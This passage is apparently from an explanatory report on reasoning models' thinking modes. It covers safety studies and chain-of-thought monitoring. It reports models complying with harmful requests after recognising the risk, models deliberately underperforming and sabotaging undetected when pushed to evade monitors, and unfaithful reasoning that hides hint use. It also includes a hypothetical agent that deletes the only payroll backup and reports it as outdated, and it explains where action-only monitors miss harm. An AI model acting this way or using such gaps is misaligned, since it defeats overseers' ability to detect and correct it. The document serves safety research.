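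The gap was also wider for bigger models. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5 percent when answering directly and 18.4 percent with thinking, because fewer than 1 percent of its reasoning chains finished. Nie and colleagues present this as an effect of size within the Qwen family, but the smallest model is from the Qwen3 generation and the larger ones are from Qwen3.5, so a change in training between generations could also have lengthened the chains.

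A customer can avoid much of the problem by reserving space for the answer, as Qwen3's thinking budget does. Nie and colleagues tested a similar approach. The model first tries a direct answer. If that attempt doesn't finish, the model thinks, and a separate step writes the answer from the reasoning, even if it is incomplete. With up to 4,096 tokens for thinking, this approach solved 74.0 percent of the MATH500 problems, more than either mode did in the tests above.

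These direct answers also contained some reasoning. They averaged about 150 tokens, which is enough for several lines of working on a grade-school problem, so the experiment probably compared short visible working with long thinking.

A company that tests both modes under a tight limit might find that thinking does worse and turn it off. It would then lose the model's chains of thought because of a problem that a higher limit could fix.

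### Decisions without any written working

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used *S1Arena-MM*, a benchmark of decisions about images, video and audio, to test how models decide without writing any reasoning. The questions include whether a meme is hateful, whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road and whether a voice is fake. With thinking off, the researchers read the model's probability for each option at the point where its answer would begin, so it could not write out any reasoning before deciding.

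Thirteen models were tested in both modes, with up to 2,048 tokens of thinking allowed per question. Thinking made all 13 more accurate on images and 12 of them more accurate on video. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B, including those for three sets of games it played from screenshots.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy (%) | 64.8 | 70.6 |
| Images, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.528 |
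| Video, accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| Video, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.509 | 0.604 |
| GameWorld, browser games (% progress) | 34.6 | 49.3 |
| BALROG, adventure and puzzle games (% progress) | 8.1 | 28.0 |
| VS-Bench, games with several players (scaled score) | 19.9 | 43.5 |

The Brier score measures how good the model's probabilities are, and lower is better. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one 90 percent scores 0.02. A model that gives the wrong one 60 percent scores 0.72, and one that gives it 90 percent scores 1.62, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

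Thinking worsened the Brier score for 10 of the 13 models on images and for 12 on video, even though it usually made them more accurate. This is probably because once a model reaches an answer in its chain of thought, it gives that answer nearly all the probability, whether or not it is right. This could matter to a moderation team that sends uncertain cases to a person, because the model would make fewer mistakes with thinking on, but fewer of the remaining ones might look uncertain.

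Thinking improved results much more in games than on single questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that errors may compound in a game because each move changes the situation the model faces next. With thinking, all 13 models made more progress in GameWorld, and 12 did in BALROG. The exception, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, fell from 9.7 to 8.5 percent. The improvement also took a lot of computation. Qwen3.8-27B used an average of 1,636 thinking tokens per move, and the games paused while it generated them.

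As in the bomb game, a little thinking could be a poor compromise. When the researchers cut each thought at 128 tokens, one model, DiffusionGemma, scored more than 13 points lower in accuracy on both images and video than it did with no thinking. The unfinished reasoning itself seems to have caused the loss, since the model still had room to answer after the cut. But DiffusionGemma generates text differently from most language models, so the size of this loss may be unusual.

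Some decisions hardly need written reasoning. The 33 models in the main comparison averaged 96.2 percent accuracy at matching a video to its caption without writing anything first. Other decisions remained hard even with thinking. On yes-or-no questions about whether objects would touch or cars would collide, no model in the thinking tests scored above 58 percent, and guessing would give 50.

Training can also make up for a lack of thinking. Three models that other developers built from Qwen3.8-27B to decide in one step made 22.0 to 33.3 percent progress in BALROG without writing anything. The original made 8.1 percent without thinking and 28.0 percent with it. This suggests that the original played poorly in direct mode partly because it wasn't trained for that kind of decision, though the models have different weights, so this isn't a comparison of modes.

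### Answering harmful requests

More competence doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. A model that reasons about a dangerous request might identify the danger and refuse, or its reasoning might lead it to justify helping.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries, with thinking on and with it off. The queries came from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts for testing whether a model's safety training holds up under attack. The classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the answers.

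| Model | Harmful answers, direct (%) | Harmful answers, thinking (%) | Net increase among 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 41.4 | 120 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 35.6 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9 | 41.5 | 212 |

Thinking made all three models more likely to give a harmful answer, and the largest model had the biggest increase. In direct-answer mode, the larger models were safer than the smallest one, but Qwen3-32B lost that advantage in thinking mode.

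When the researchers then read the chains of thought, they found that in nearly 80 percent of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had identified the risk but answered anyway, a pattern they call self-jailbreak. The most common justification was that adding a warning would be enough. In most other cases, the justification was that the user had an innocent purpose.

Self-persuasion in the chain of thought could plausibly lead to harmful answers, but it can explain only part of the problem. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 30.9 percent of the queries even without a chain of thought. The net increase from thinking equals about a quarter of the harmful answers in thinking mode.

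Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, also switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models, but found that the effect depended on model size. They used 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. A language model graded each answer for how much harm it could cause and how easily someone could carry it out. A program searched the answers for standard refusal phrases.

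Thinking made answers riskier in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, and in the flagship, with 235 billion. In mid-sized models, it made answers less risky, harder to act on and more likely to contain a refusal.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to a tendency to help at all costs. In their tests, the flagship often treated a malicious goal as a reasonable assumption and based its reasoning on it. In thinking mode, it inferred the user's intent before steering towards a safe alternative on 71 percent of the queries, while the five models with 4 to 32 billion weights did so on 86 to 93 percent. The flagship also gave no explicit refusal on 80 percent of the queries, compared with 46 percent for Qwen3-32B.

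Size may not be the whole explanation, since only one model is at the top of the size range. But the difference between those last two models is hard to attribute to the broad training recipe, because the Qwen team put both through the same four stages of post-training.

The two studies' results conflict for mid-sized Qwen3 models. Mao and colleagues found that thinking increased harmful answers in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, while Gao and colleagues found that it made mid-sized models safer.

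### How much of a refusal comes from thinking

Both explanations assume that the model decides during its thinking whether to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this assumption on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model responded to 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, and four classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal.

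The researchers first trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on each model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the probe correctly rated the first as more likely to end in refusal 84 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The first word itself was a far worse predictor, so the probe was using information in the internal state that a reader couldn't see.

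A good prediction doesn't prove that thinking has no effect. Many requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that the right response is obvious from the start, as the researchers acknowledge. They therefore ran a second test, in which they cut each chain of thought after its first 20 percent and had the model write eight final answers from that point. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, they measured disagreement as:

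4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure is 1 when half the answers are refusals, about 0.44 when seven of the eight are, and 0 when all eight agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model, so the eight answers usually agreed. This means that whether the model would refuse was usually settled before the remaining 80 percent of the reasoning.

The third test compared the modes directly by having each model answer every prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. The majority response was the same in both modes for between 70 and 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

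Where thinking changed the outcome, no model got better at both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more likely to comply with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

Only Qwen3-8B in this group is a hybrid with its own direct-answer mode. The researchers made the other models skip thinking by cutting the chain of thought to nothing, which those models may not have been trained to handle. But thinking made Qwen3-8B more compliant, which agrees with what Mao and colleagues found.

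In self-jailbreak, a chain of thought recognises a danger and then argues for complying anyway. This argument may not cause the harmful answer. Ri and colleagues examined passages in which the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. They had the model answer 100 times from just before each switch and 100 times from just after. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers. In about three-quarters of all cases, at least 95 percent of the answers generated from before the switch already had the same outcome, either refusal or compliance.

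Some self-persuasion may therefore accompany a decision the model was going to make anyway, but the findings don't rule out a real effect in other cases. Among the switches that made a significant difference, 87 to 98 percent moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. A small number of genuine changes could produce the increases of 3 to 11 points that Mao and colleagues measured.

### Why the results disagree

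One reason the safety studies disagree is that they measure different things. All three tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and it looked like a different model in each:

| Study | Harmful requests | Judge | Result for Qwen3-8B with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak | One classifier | Harmful answers to 41.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | 1,128 queries at three levels of severity | A language model for risk, phrase matching for refusals | No explicit refusal on 70.2%, but average risk about a tenth of the maximum |
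| Ri and colleagues | 2,500 prompts from harder benchmarks | Four classifiers | Compliance with 86.9% |

The middle row shows how much the result depends on the definition. If a model ignores a request for a weapon and explains how to report a threat, phrase matching would count the answer as a failure because it contains no standard refusal phrase. Someone grading the answer's risk would probably find it acceptable.

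The effect of reasoning may also depend on the type of request. It might help a model recognise the danger in a plainly worded request but give it more chances to accept the cover story in a disguised one. That would fit the difference between the *SafeRBench* and WildJailbreak results, though neither study tested the idea by rewording the same requests.

Chance and sampling also affect the measured rates. In their main experiments, Mao and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak and reported harmful answers to 35.2 percent. When they compared the two modes on 2,000 queries from the same collection, the rate with thinking was 41.5 percent. This difference of 6.3 percentage points is larger than the effect of thinking they found for either of the smaller models.

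Safety training can change the results far more than the mode does. Mao and colleagues retrained Qwen3-32B on corrected versions of its own reasoning, in which it recognised the risk and heeded it. Harmful answers on the 250 prompts fell from 35.2 to 3.2 percent, and the model's score on competition mathematics stayed about the same. The model was still thinking after the retraining, which weakens any claim that thinking is inherently dangerous.

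A model that gives fewer harmful answers can also refuse more harmless prompts, however. Ri and colleagues tested a training method called ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B. Compliance with harmful prompts fell from 86.9 to 30.9 percent, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0 to 44.6 percent. Mao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues compared the modes using only harmful queries, so their results can't show whether a model had become better at recognising danger or just refused more often.

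The two training experiments measured safety with thinking on, so it is unclear whether the models' direct answers improved too. They might have, because both modes share the same weights. But a hybrid can also learn to associate a behaviour with the conditions in which it was trained, which is why SK Telecom paired thinking and direct responses to the same prompts. If nearly all of a developer's safety examples include a chain of thought, the model may refuse less reliably when it answers directly. Safety examples that contain only direct answers could have the opposite effect. None of these studies varied which mode the safety training covered, so this explanation is possible but not demonstrated.

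With thinking on, middle-sized Qwen3 models were safer on the *SafeRBench* queries, and GPT-OSS-20B was safer on the harmful prompts used by Ri and colleagues. But thinking was riskier for three Qwen3 models on WildJailbreak and for the Qwen3 flagship on *SafeRBench*. A developer can't assume either result holds for another model without testing that model in both modes, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

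Even that would leave important gaps for agents, because these safety comparisons measure whether a model agrees to produce harmful content, not how the mode affects vulnerability to prompt injection, cheating on tests or lying to users. An agent that pays invoices may never receive an openly harmful request, so its refusal rate wouldn't show whether it is more likely to obey an instruction hidden in an invoice when it skips thinking.

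## What a monitor loses when there is no thinking block

An agent that pays a fraudulent invoice may have misread it, obeyed an instruction hidden in it, or recognised the fraud and paid anyway. The payment looks the same in every case. Overseers read the chain of thought partly to tell these cases apart, which they can't do when the model acts without writing one.

### What reasoning can show that an action can't

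A chain of thought can contain at least four things that the action leaves out. The table illustrates them with an invented agent that handles insurance claims.

| What the chain of thought may show | What the agent might write | What the action shows |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the action | The claim form tells me to skip the checks, so I'll approve it. | An approval |
| Alternatives it rejected | I could ask for the missing receipt, but denying the claim is quicker. | A denial |
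| Awareness of being tested | These names look made up. This is probably a test, so I'll follow every rule. | A correct decision |
| A plan for later steps | I'll raise the payment limit now and make the transfer tomorrow. | A change to one setting |

The action in the third row gives an overseer no reason for suspicion. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model pretends to have goals people would approve of, its chain of thought often shows this, even if the model does nothing wrong. They add that developers who read the reasoning can find faults in their own tests, such as software bugs or questions the model had memorised.

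OpenAI relies on written reasoning to measure whether a model is aware of being tested. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Oversight gaming is a narrower category in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. OpenAI stresses that it measures metagaming only where the model puts it into words. The same method would therefore detect none in a direct answer, even if signs of a test had changed the model's behaviour.

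### Why hard tasks bring reasoning into the open

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. The first is that models have to write out any long enough series of dependent steps. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers in one direction as they produce each token. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. People can usually follow the written steps because the model learned to write from human language.

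The researchers expect many of the most severe harms to require this kind of reasoning. A model would have to plan ahead to secretly copy its own weights to another computer or sabotage a project without getting caught. If it can't do so without writing out some of its reasoning, a monitor has something to read in the cases that matter most. The researchers acknowledge that the incriminating part of the reasoning could still take place inside the model and never appear in the text.

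The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning by habit, or propensity, even when they could manage without it, and a monitor can catch misbehaviour in this reasoning too. But a change in training can remove the habit, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much the success of monitoring so far has depended on it.

If a harmful task requires written reasoning, a model that skips the thinking block should either fail or reason in its visible answer, where an action-only monitor can read it. If the task doesn't require written reasoning, the model can still do the harm, but there is no thinking block where it might have revealed its reasoning out of habit. The monitor therefore mainly loses evidence of harmful actions that are easy for the model, and this group grows as models become able to do harder tasks without written reasoning.

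OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that even in thinking mode, monitoring is weakest on easy tasks. Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

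### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of how useful a chain of thought is to a human reader. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output. A language model grades each from 0 to 4. These examples, condensed from the grading instructions, concern the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

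| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A full calculation that names the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| A single line stating that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

The researchers applied the measures to five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks. Average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100%, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. These scores cover only problems that were hard enough to call for a chain of thought and that the model answered correctly. On an easy problem, the written reasoning might be a justification produced after the model had in effect settled on its answer.

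An empty thinking block has no reasoning to score for coverage. To help check that their grader noticed missing reasoning, Emmons and colleagues replaced whole chains of thought with nothing. The rubric gives a blank chain of thought a zero on a hard problem. But an easy decision may not have involved any intermediate steps to write down, and the method leaves out easy tasks anyway. A hybrid model could therefore score 99 percent for coverage while answering most everyday requests directly. If it thinks on 30 requests out of 100, the score can describe at most those 30.

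Coverage also measures whether the text explains the answer, which may not be the information a monitor needs. An agent could write out every step of a payment calculation without mentioning that the recipient's account number had changed since the last invoice. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that training a model to reason briefly can remove information that monitors need, because the model keeps only what the task requires. When the task requires no written reasoning, the same pressure can remove all of the reasoning text.

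### How much an action-only monitor misses

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) examines whether models are harder to monitor when they do extra unwritten computation by running the same layers several times before writing each token. Because the experiment gave monitors different parts of the same responses, its results also show how much a monitor gains from seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer.

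The researchers added a cue to the question in each of eight tasks. In five tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was an extra condition that the model should take into account. The language model Qwen3.8-27B then acted as a monitor, judging whether the tested model's text revealed that it had relied on the cue.

The score allows for questions the model would have got right anyway. If b is the success rate without the cue and w is the rate with it, then:

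share of successes due to the cue = (w − b) / w

score = share of successes the monitor flags ÷ share due to the cue, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time without the cue and 80 percent with it. The cue then accounts for 75 percent of the successes with the cue. If the monitor flags 60 percent of all those successes, the score is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80.

The table gives the scores, in percent, for a model called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at its usual setting of four loops.

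| Task | Cue | Answer only | Chain of thought only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Condition | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Knowledge | Condition | 80.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Preference | Condition | 83.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Health | Correct answer | 4.2 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| Safety | Correct answer | 4.1 | 28.5 | 31.7 |
| Engineering | Correct answer | 14.3 | 55.8 | 61.0 |
| Logic | Correct answer | 1.1 | 73.2 | 83.4 |
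| Science | Correct answer | 5.0 | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| Average | | 35.9 | 72.2 | 74.7 |

Adding the chain of thought to the answer doubled the monitor's average score, while adding the answer to the chain of thought raised it by only 2.5 points. But most of the gap comes from the five tasks where the cue was the correct answer. On those tasks, the action-only monitor averaged 5.7 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for the monitor that read only the reasoning. A correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it. An extra condition is probably easier to detect from the answer, because it changes what the answer says.

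The gap remained when Wang and colleagues told the model to hide the cue's influence. The average fell to 21.6 percent for the answer alone and to 64.3 percent for the chain of thought alone.

These figures come from a small model that was given harmless cues and produced written answers rather than commands to other software. The experiment is also better evidence about withheld reasoning than about reasoning that never took place, because the model wrote a chain of thought every time and the researchers hid it from the action-only monitor. A model that skips thinking might explain itself more in its answer, or it might do worse at the task.

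The split between the two kinds of task helps answer the objection that an overseer can still see everything the model does. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), whether a monitor that reads the output has the advantage over one that reads the reasoning depends on how much the output reveals about the matter in question beyond what is already in the prompt and the chain of thought. For example, a monitor can tell whether an agent deleted a file from the command, but not from a stated intention to delete it.

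The command an agent used to delete a file may not show why the agent deleted it. Monitoring only actions should therefore work well when the action is clearly harmful, such as a transfer to an account that a bank has already linked to fraud. It should work badly when the harm depends on the reason for the action, as when a model deliberately gives a weak answer on a safety test.

### If the reasoning is often unfaithful

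A sceptic could argue that overseers lose little, because chains of thought often leave out what influenced the answer. There is good evidence of such reasoning, which researchers call unfaithful. In April 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that used a hint also mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When the hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

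Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings less than 2 percent of their chains of thought mentioned doing so. The chains of thought often contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on similar hints and found that they acknowledged the hints 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's suggested explanations are that the hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed. The average for the same responses was 69.7 percent with one judging method and 82.6 percent with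 another.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints, though at relatively low rates. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that a model's written reasoning can omit a hint without being unfaithful.

The strongest reply to the sceptic is that even an incomplete or misleading chain of thought may contain the signs of misbehaviour a monitor needs. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this. The researchers gave models mathematics problems too hard for them to solve, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, so the models were unlikely to guess them. OpenAI's o3 then read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and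 judged whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue.

This detector caught 99.3 percent of the cases where a model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of the cases where there was none. It still caught about 99 percent when the clue was simple enough for the models to understand without a chain of thought, although the models often failed to mention such clues.

A false explanation can still expose a model. In one of METR's invented examples, a model fails to solve a problem and then credits the right number to "divine inspiration". The reason is untrue, but a reader can tell that the number didn't come from the mathematics. If the model had answered directly, the detector would have had only the number.

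METR also found support for the necessity argument. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought, the researchers found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. But they had prompted the models to use the clues, and using a clue is only a stand-in for harmful reasoning, so a model trying to conceal sabotage could be harder to catch.

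Young's data also suggest that visible answers are a poor substitute for thinking text, even when that text is unfaithful. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of thinking text but only 28.6 percent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. The search was crude, and these models had already reasoned in the thinking block, which left less need for explanation in the answer. Even so, the gap appeared in all 12 models.

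The argument that a monitor loses little without a thinking block is strongest for easy decisions. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that harder tasks might force a model to reveal more. Hybrid models skip thinking mostly on requests that are easy for them, so the missing blocks would probably be less informative, on average, than the ones they do write.

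### Easy steps with large consequences

If easy decisions rarely did much harm, missing reasoning would matter little. But difficulty and consequences are separate questions, as these examples show.

| | Small consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for the model** | Looking up a shop's opening hours | Deleting a backup, approving a payment, denying a claim |
| **Hard for the model** | Solving a competition mathematics problem | Planning a long campaign of sabotage |

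According to the necessity argument, many of the worst harms take planning, so an action's difficulty and its harm are related. But OpenAI's examples of destructive actions by agents include unauthorised transactions and data loss, and either may take a single command. The same command may also be routine in one place and disastrous in another. For example, deleting a backup is no harder for a model when it is the only copy of the data.

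A decision can also be easy on average but hard in some cases. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims and should deny 950 of them. A model that denies every claim in one step is right 95 percent of the time, so a developer might reasonably class the task as easy. The 50 claims it wrongly denies are the unusual ones, where reasoning would have been most useful to the model and to anyone checking its work.

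Training can reinforce the problem in agents. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, developed a method called RACE that teaches an agent to skip reasoning at some steps. It starts from a successful run in which the agent reasoned before every action. From the second step on, the method removes the reasoning at one step at a time and measures how much less likely that action and each later one become:

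decrease = average log-probability of the action's tokens before the removal − the same average after it

If every decrease stays below a set threshold, the method leaves that reasoning out and trains the agent to act directly. This tests whether the agent could have predicted the action without the reasoning. Like the rewards for choosing a mode, the test does not measure the stakes of the action. If the agent's earlier work points clearly to a deletion, the delete command can be as predictable as a command to list files, and the method will treat the two alike.

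After this training, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights skipped reasoning at 70 percent of its steps in a science simulation, 56 percent in an online shop and 52 percent in a set of simulated apps, but only 6 percent in a search-based question-answering task. Its success rates stayed within 1.4 percentage points of those from ordinary training, and it used 32 to 80 percent fewer reasoning tokens. A developer who looked only at success rates and token use would have good reason to adopt the method.

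### One missing block among 40 requests

In a hypothetical case, an investigator reviews the work of an agent that a company asked to free up space on a server. The agent made 40 requests to the model, which used extended thinking for three of them.

| Request | Thinking tokens | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,840 | Lists the server's folders |
| 2–13 | 0 | Measures the size of each folder |
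| 14 | 420 | Compresses old log files |
| 15–26 | 0 | Checks the compressed files |
| 27 | 310 | Moves three finished projects to cheaper storage |
| 28–30 | 0 | Opens the remaining folders, ending with one called backup_old |
| 31 | 0 | Deletes backup_old |
| 32–40 | 0 | Checks the free space and writes a report |

The folder held the only copy of last year's payroll records. The log contains the command that deleted the folder, the time, and the list of files the agent received at request 30. It also contains the agent's final report that it had removed outdated backups.

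The agent may have relied on the folder's name, followed an instruction planted in one of the files, or recognised the payroll records and deleted them anyway. The investigator can search the files for a planted instruction, but finding one wouldn't prove that the agent acted on it. Depending on the cause, the company might need to restrict the agent's permissions, screen the text it reads, or stop using the model.

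The agent could have planned the deletion in an earlier thinking block, which would make the missing one less important. For instance, at request 27 it might have written that it would delete old backups after checking for newer copies. The investigator would then know that the agent had skipped its own check.

Cheng and colleagues tested how many later actions a model could reproduce from earlier reasoning. They took successful runs and deleted all reasoning after a certain step. At each later step, they had the model generate four actions and counted how many matched the original. Some reasoning was enough for only the next action, and some was enough for several. The objection therefore holds for some steps. However, a match shows only that the model could reproduce the action, and a reader might still find no reason for it in the earlier text.

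In the example, the thinking block at request 27 can't supply the missing reasoning, because the agent first opened backup_old at request 30. This sequence would be ordinary in practice, since Anthropic says that requests handling tool results may involve no thinking.

### What missing reasoning does to detection

A simple formula shows how missing reasoning affects the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches:

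overall detection = (1 − s) × r₁ + s × r₀

Here, s is the share of harmful actions with no chain of thought, r₁ is the detection rate for harmful actions with a chain of thought, and r₀ is the rate for those without one. The table uses r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.5, which are illustrative values, not experimental results.

| Share of harmful actions with no reasoning (s) | Overall detection | Harmful actions missed per 100 |
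|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 |

As s rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the monitor misses more than twice as many harmful actions, although it is no worse at reading either kind of record.

An overseer can't infer s, the share of harmful actions taken without thinking, from the share of all requests handled without thinking. A model that skips thinking on 60 percent of its requests might still think before nearly all of its harmful actions, which would make s small. If its harmful actions were mostly short commands issued after a tool result, s could be well above 0.6. Estimating s would require a set of known harmful actions, and those taken without reasoning are the hardest to find.

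The table may also overstate what thinking would have achieved. It implies that the monitor would have caught 90 percent of all harmful actions if the model had thought every time. But if the skipped cases are easy, their chains of thought might have revealed less. Suppose the monitor would have caught only 60 percent of the harmful actions in those cases, even with reasoning to read. At s = 0.6, thinking every time would then give a detection rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. Skipping thinking would have lowered the detection rate by 6 percentage points, rather than the 24 that the table implies.

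METR's results suggest a larger loss than Anthropic's experiments do, because METR's detector did well even on simple clues. Both used exam questions with planted clues, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the loss for payments or deletions.

Detection rates also mean little without the rate of false alarms. METR's detector wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the honest runs. At that rate, a million honest actions would produce 38,000 false alarms. A monitor with less to read has to flag more honest actions or let more harmful ones through, and the formula above accounts only for the harmful actions it misses.

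### Explaining a decision afterwards

A record has uses besides monitoring. Someone whose insurance claim was denied may want to know why, and an auditor may need to determine whether the insurer followed its own rules.

A chain of thought alone doesn't settle either question, because it may leave out what drove the decision. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticises researchers who treat it as a way to interpret a model, and finds the practice especially common where decisions have serious consequences. In its sample, 16 of 42 papers on medical AI did this, and so did 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

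A thinking block can give an auditor stated reasons to check. Suppose an agent denies an insurance claim and writes in its thinking block that the policy excludes flood damage. The auditor can look up the exclusion and may find that the agent misread it. Without the thinking block, the auditor has only the denial and the claimant's file, so they have to work through the case again and can at best show that the decision was wrong.

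An insurer that uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an API would have received at most a summary of this reasoning anyway, and the claimant would probably have seen none of it.

The hardest case for an auditor is a correct decision made for a bad reason. Suppose the agent denied a claim because of the claimant's postcode, but the policy excluded the damage anyway. A chain of thought might have mentioned the postcode. Without one, an auditor who examined only that case would see a denial that matches the rules and have no reason to look further.

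## How much a model can do without written reasoning

According to the necessity argument, a model has to write out a harmful plan only if it can't carry out the plan without a chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought therefore gives overseers less protection as models handle harder tasks in direct-answer mode.

Researchers measure a model's capability without a chain of thought (CoT) by its no-CoT time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete without a CoT at a set success rate, usually 50%. A model with a ten-minute horizon solves about half of the problems that take a person ten minutes, although the model itself may answer in a moment.

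### How to measure a time horizon

The tester first has to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to give its final answer as the very first token and then stop. Most of the paper's tests call for a one-token answer, so mode leakage can't inflate the results on those tests. Astra rejects the "none" setting for reasoning effort, so the paper used low effort and checked that the model had produced no reasoning tokens.

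They then compared the model's success rate, adjusted for lucky guesses, with the time each problem takes a person, and fitted a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human working time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, it is one half. One fit for Astra gave h = 18.7 minutes and b = 0.554. On that curve, the model succeeds on 84 percent of one-minute tasks, 59 percent of ten-minute tasks and 26 percent of two-hour tasks.

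The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model can still sometimes complete tasks beyond its horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 80 percent success, the same fit gives a horizon of only 1.5 minutes. A business would rarely accept a tool that fails half the time, but a model with many chances to do harm might need to succeed only once.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics without written reasoning. He also found that horizons had been doubling every nine months. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimated slightly slower growth, with horizons doubling roughly every year.

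The exact prompt also affects accuracy. Greenblatt found that repeating the problem substantially improves a model's answers. The researchers testing Astra added a meaningless string of numbers, counting up from 1, after each question. With 500 numbers, accuracy in competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1 percent, probably because processing the numbers gives the model more computation before it has to answer. The added numbers made no difference on several other tests and lowered accuracy on one.

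### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the model's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about three doublings, or more than two years of progress at the rate Greenblatt found.

OpenAI's system card for Astra includes AISI's warning that contamination may have inflated the figure. If the training data contained some of the test problems, the model could have recalled answers without working them out. AISI also had little time for its tests.

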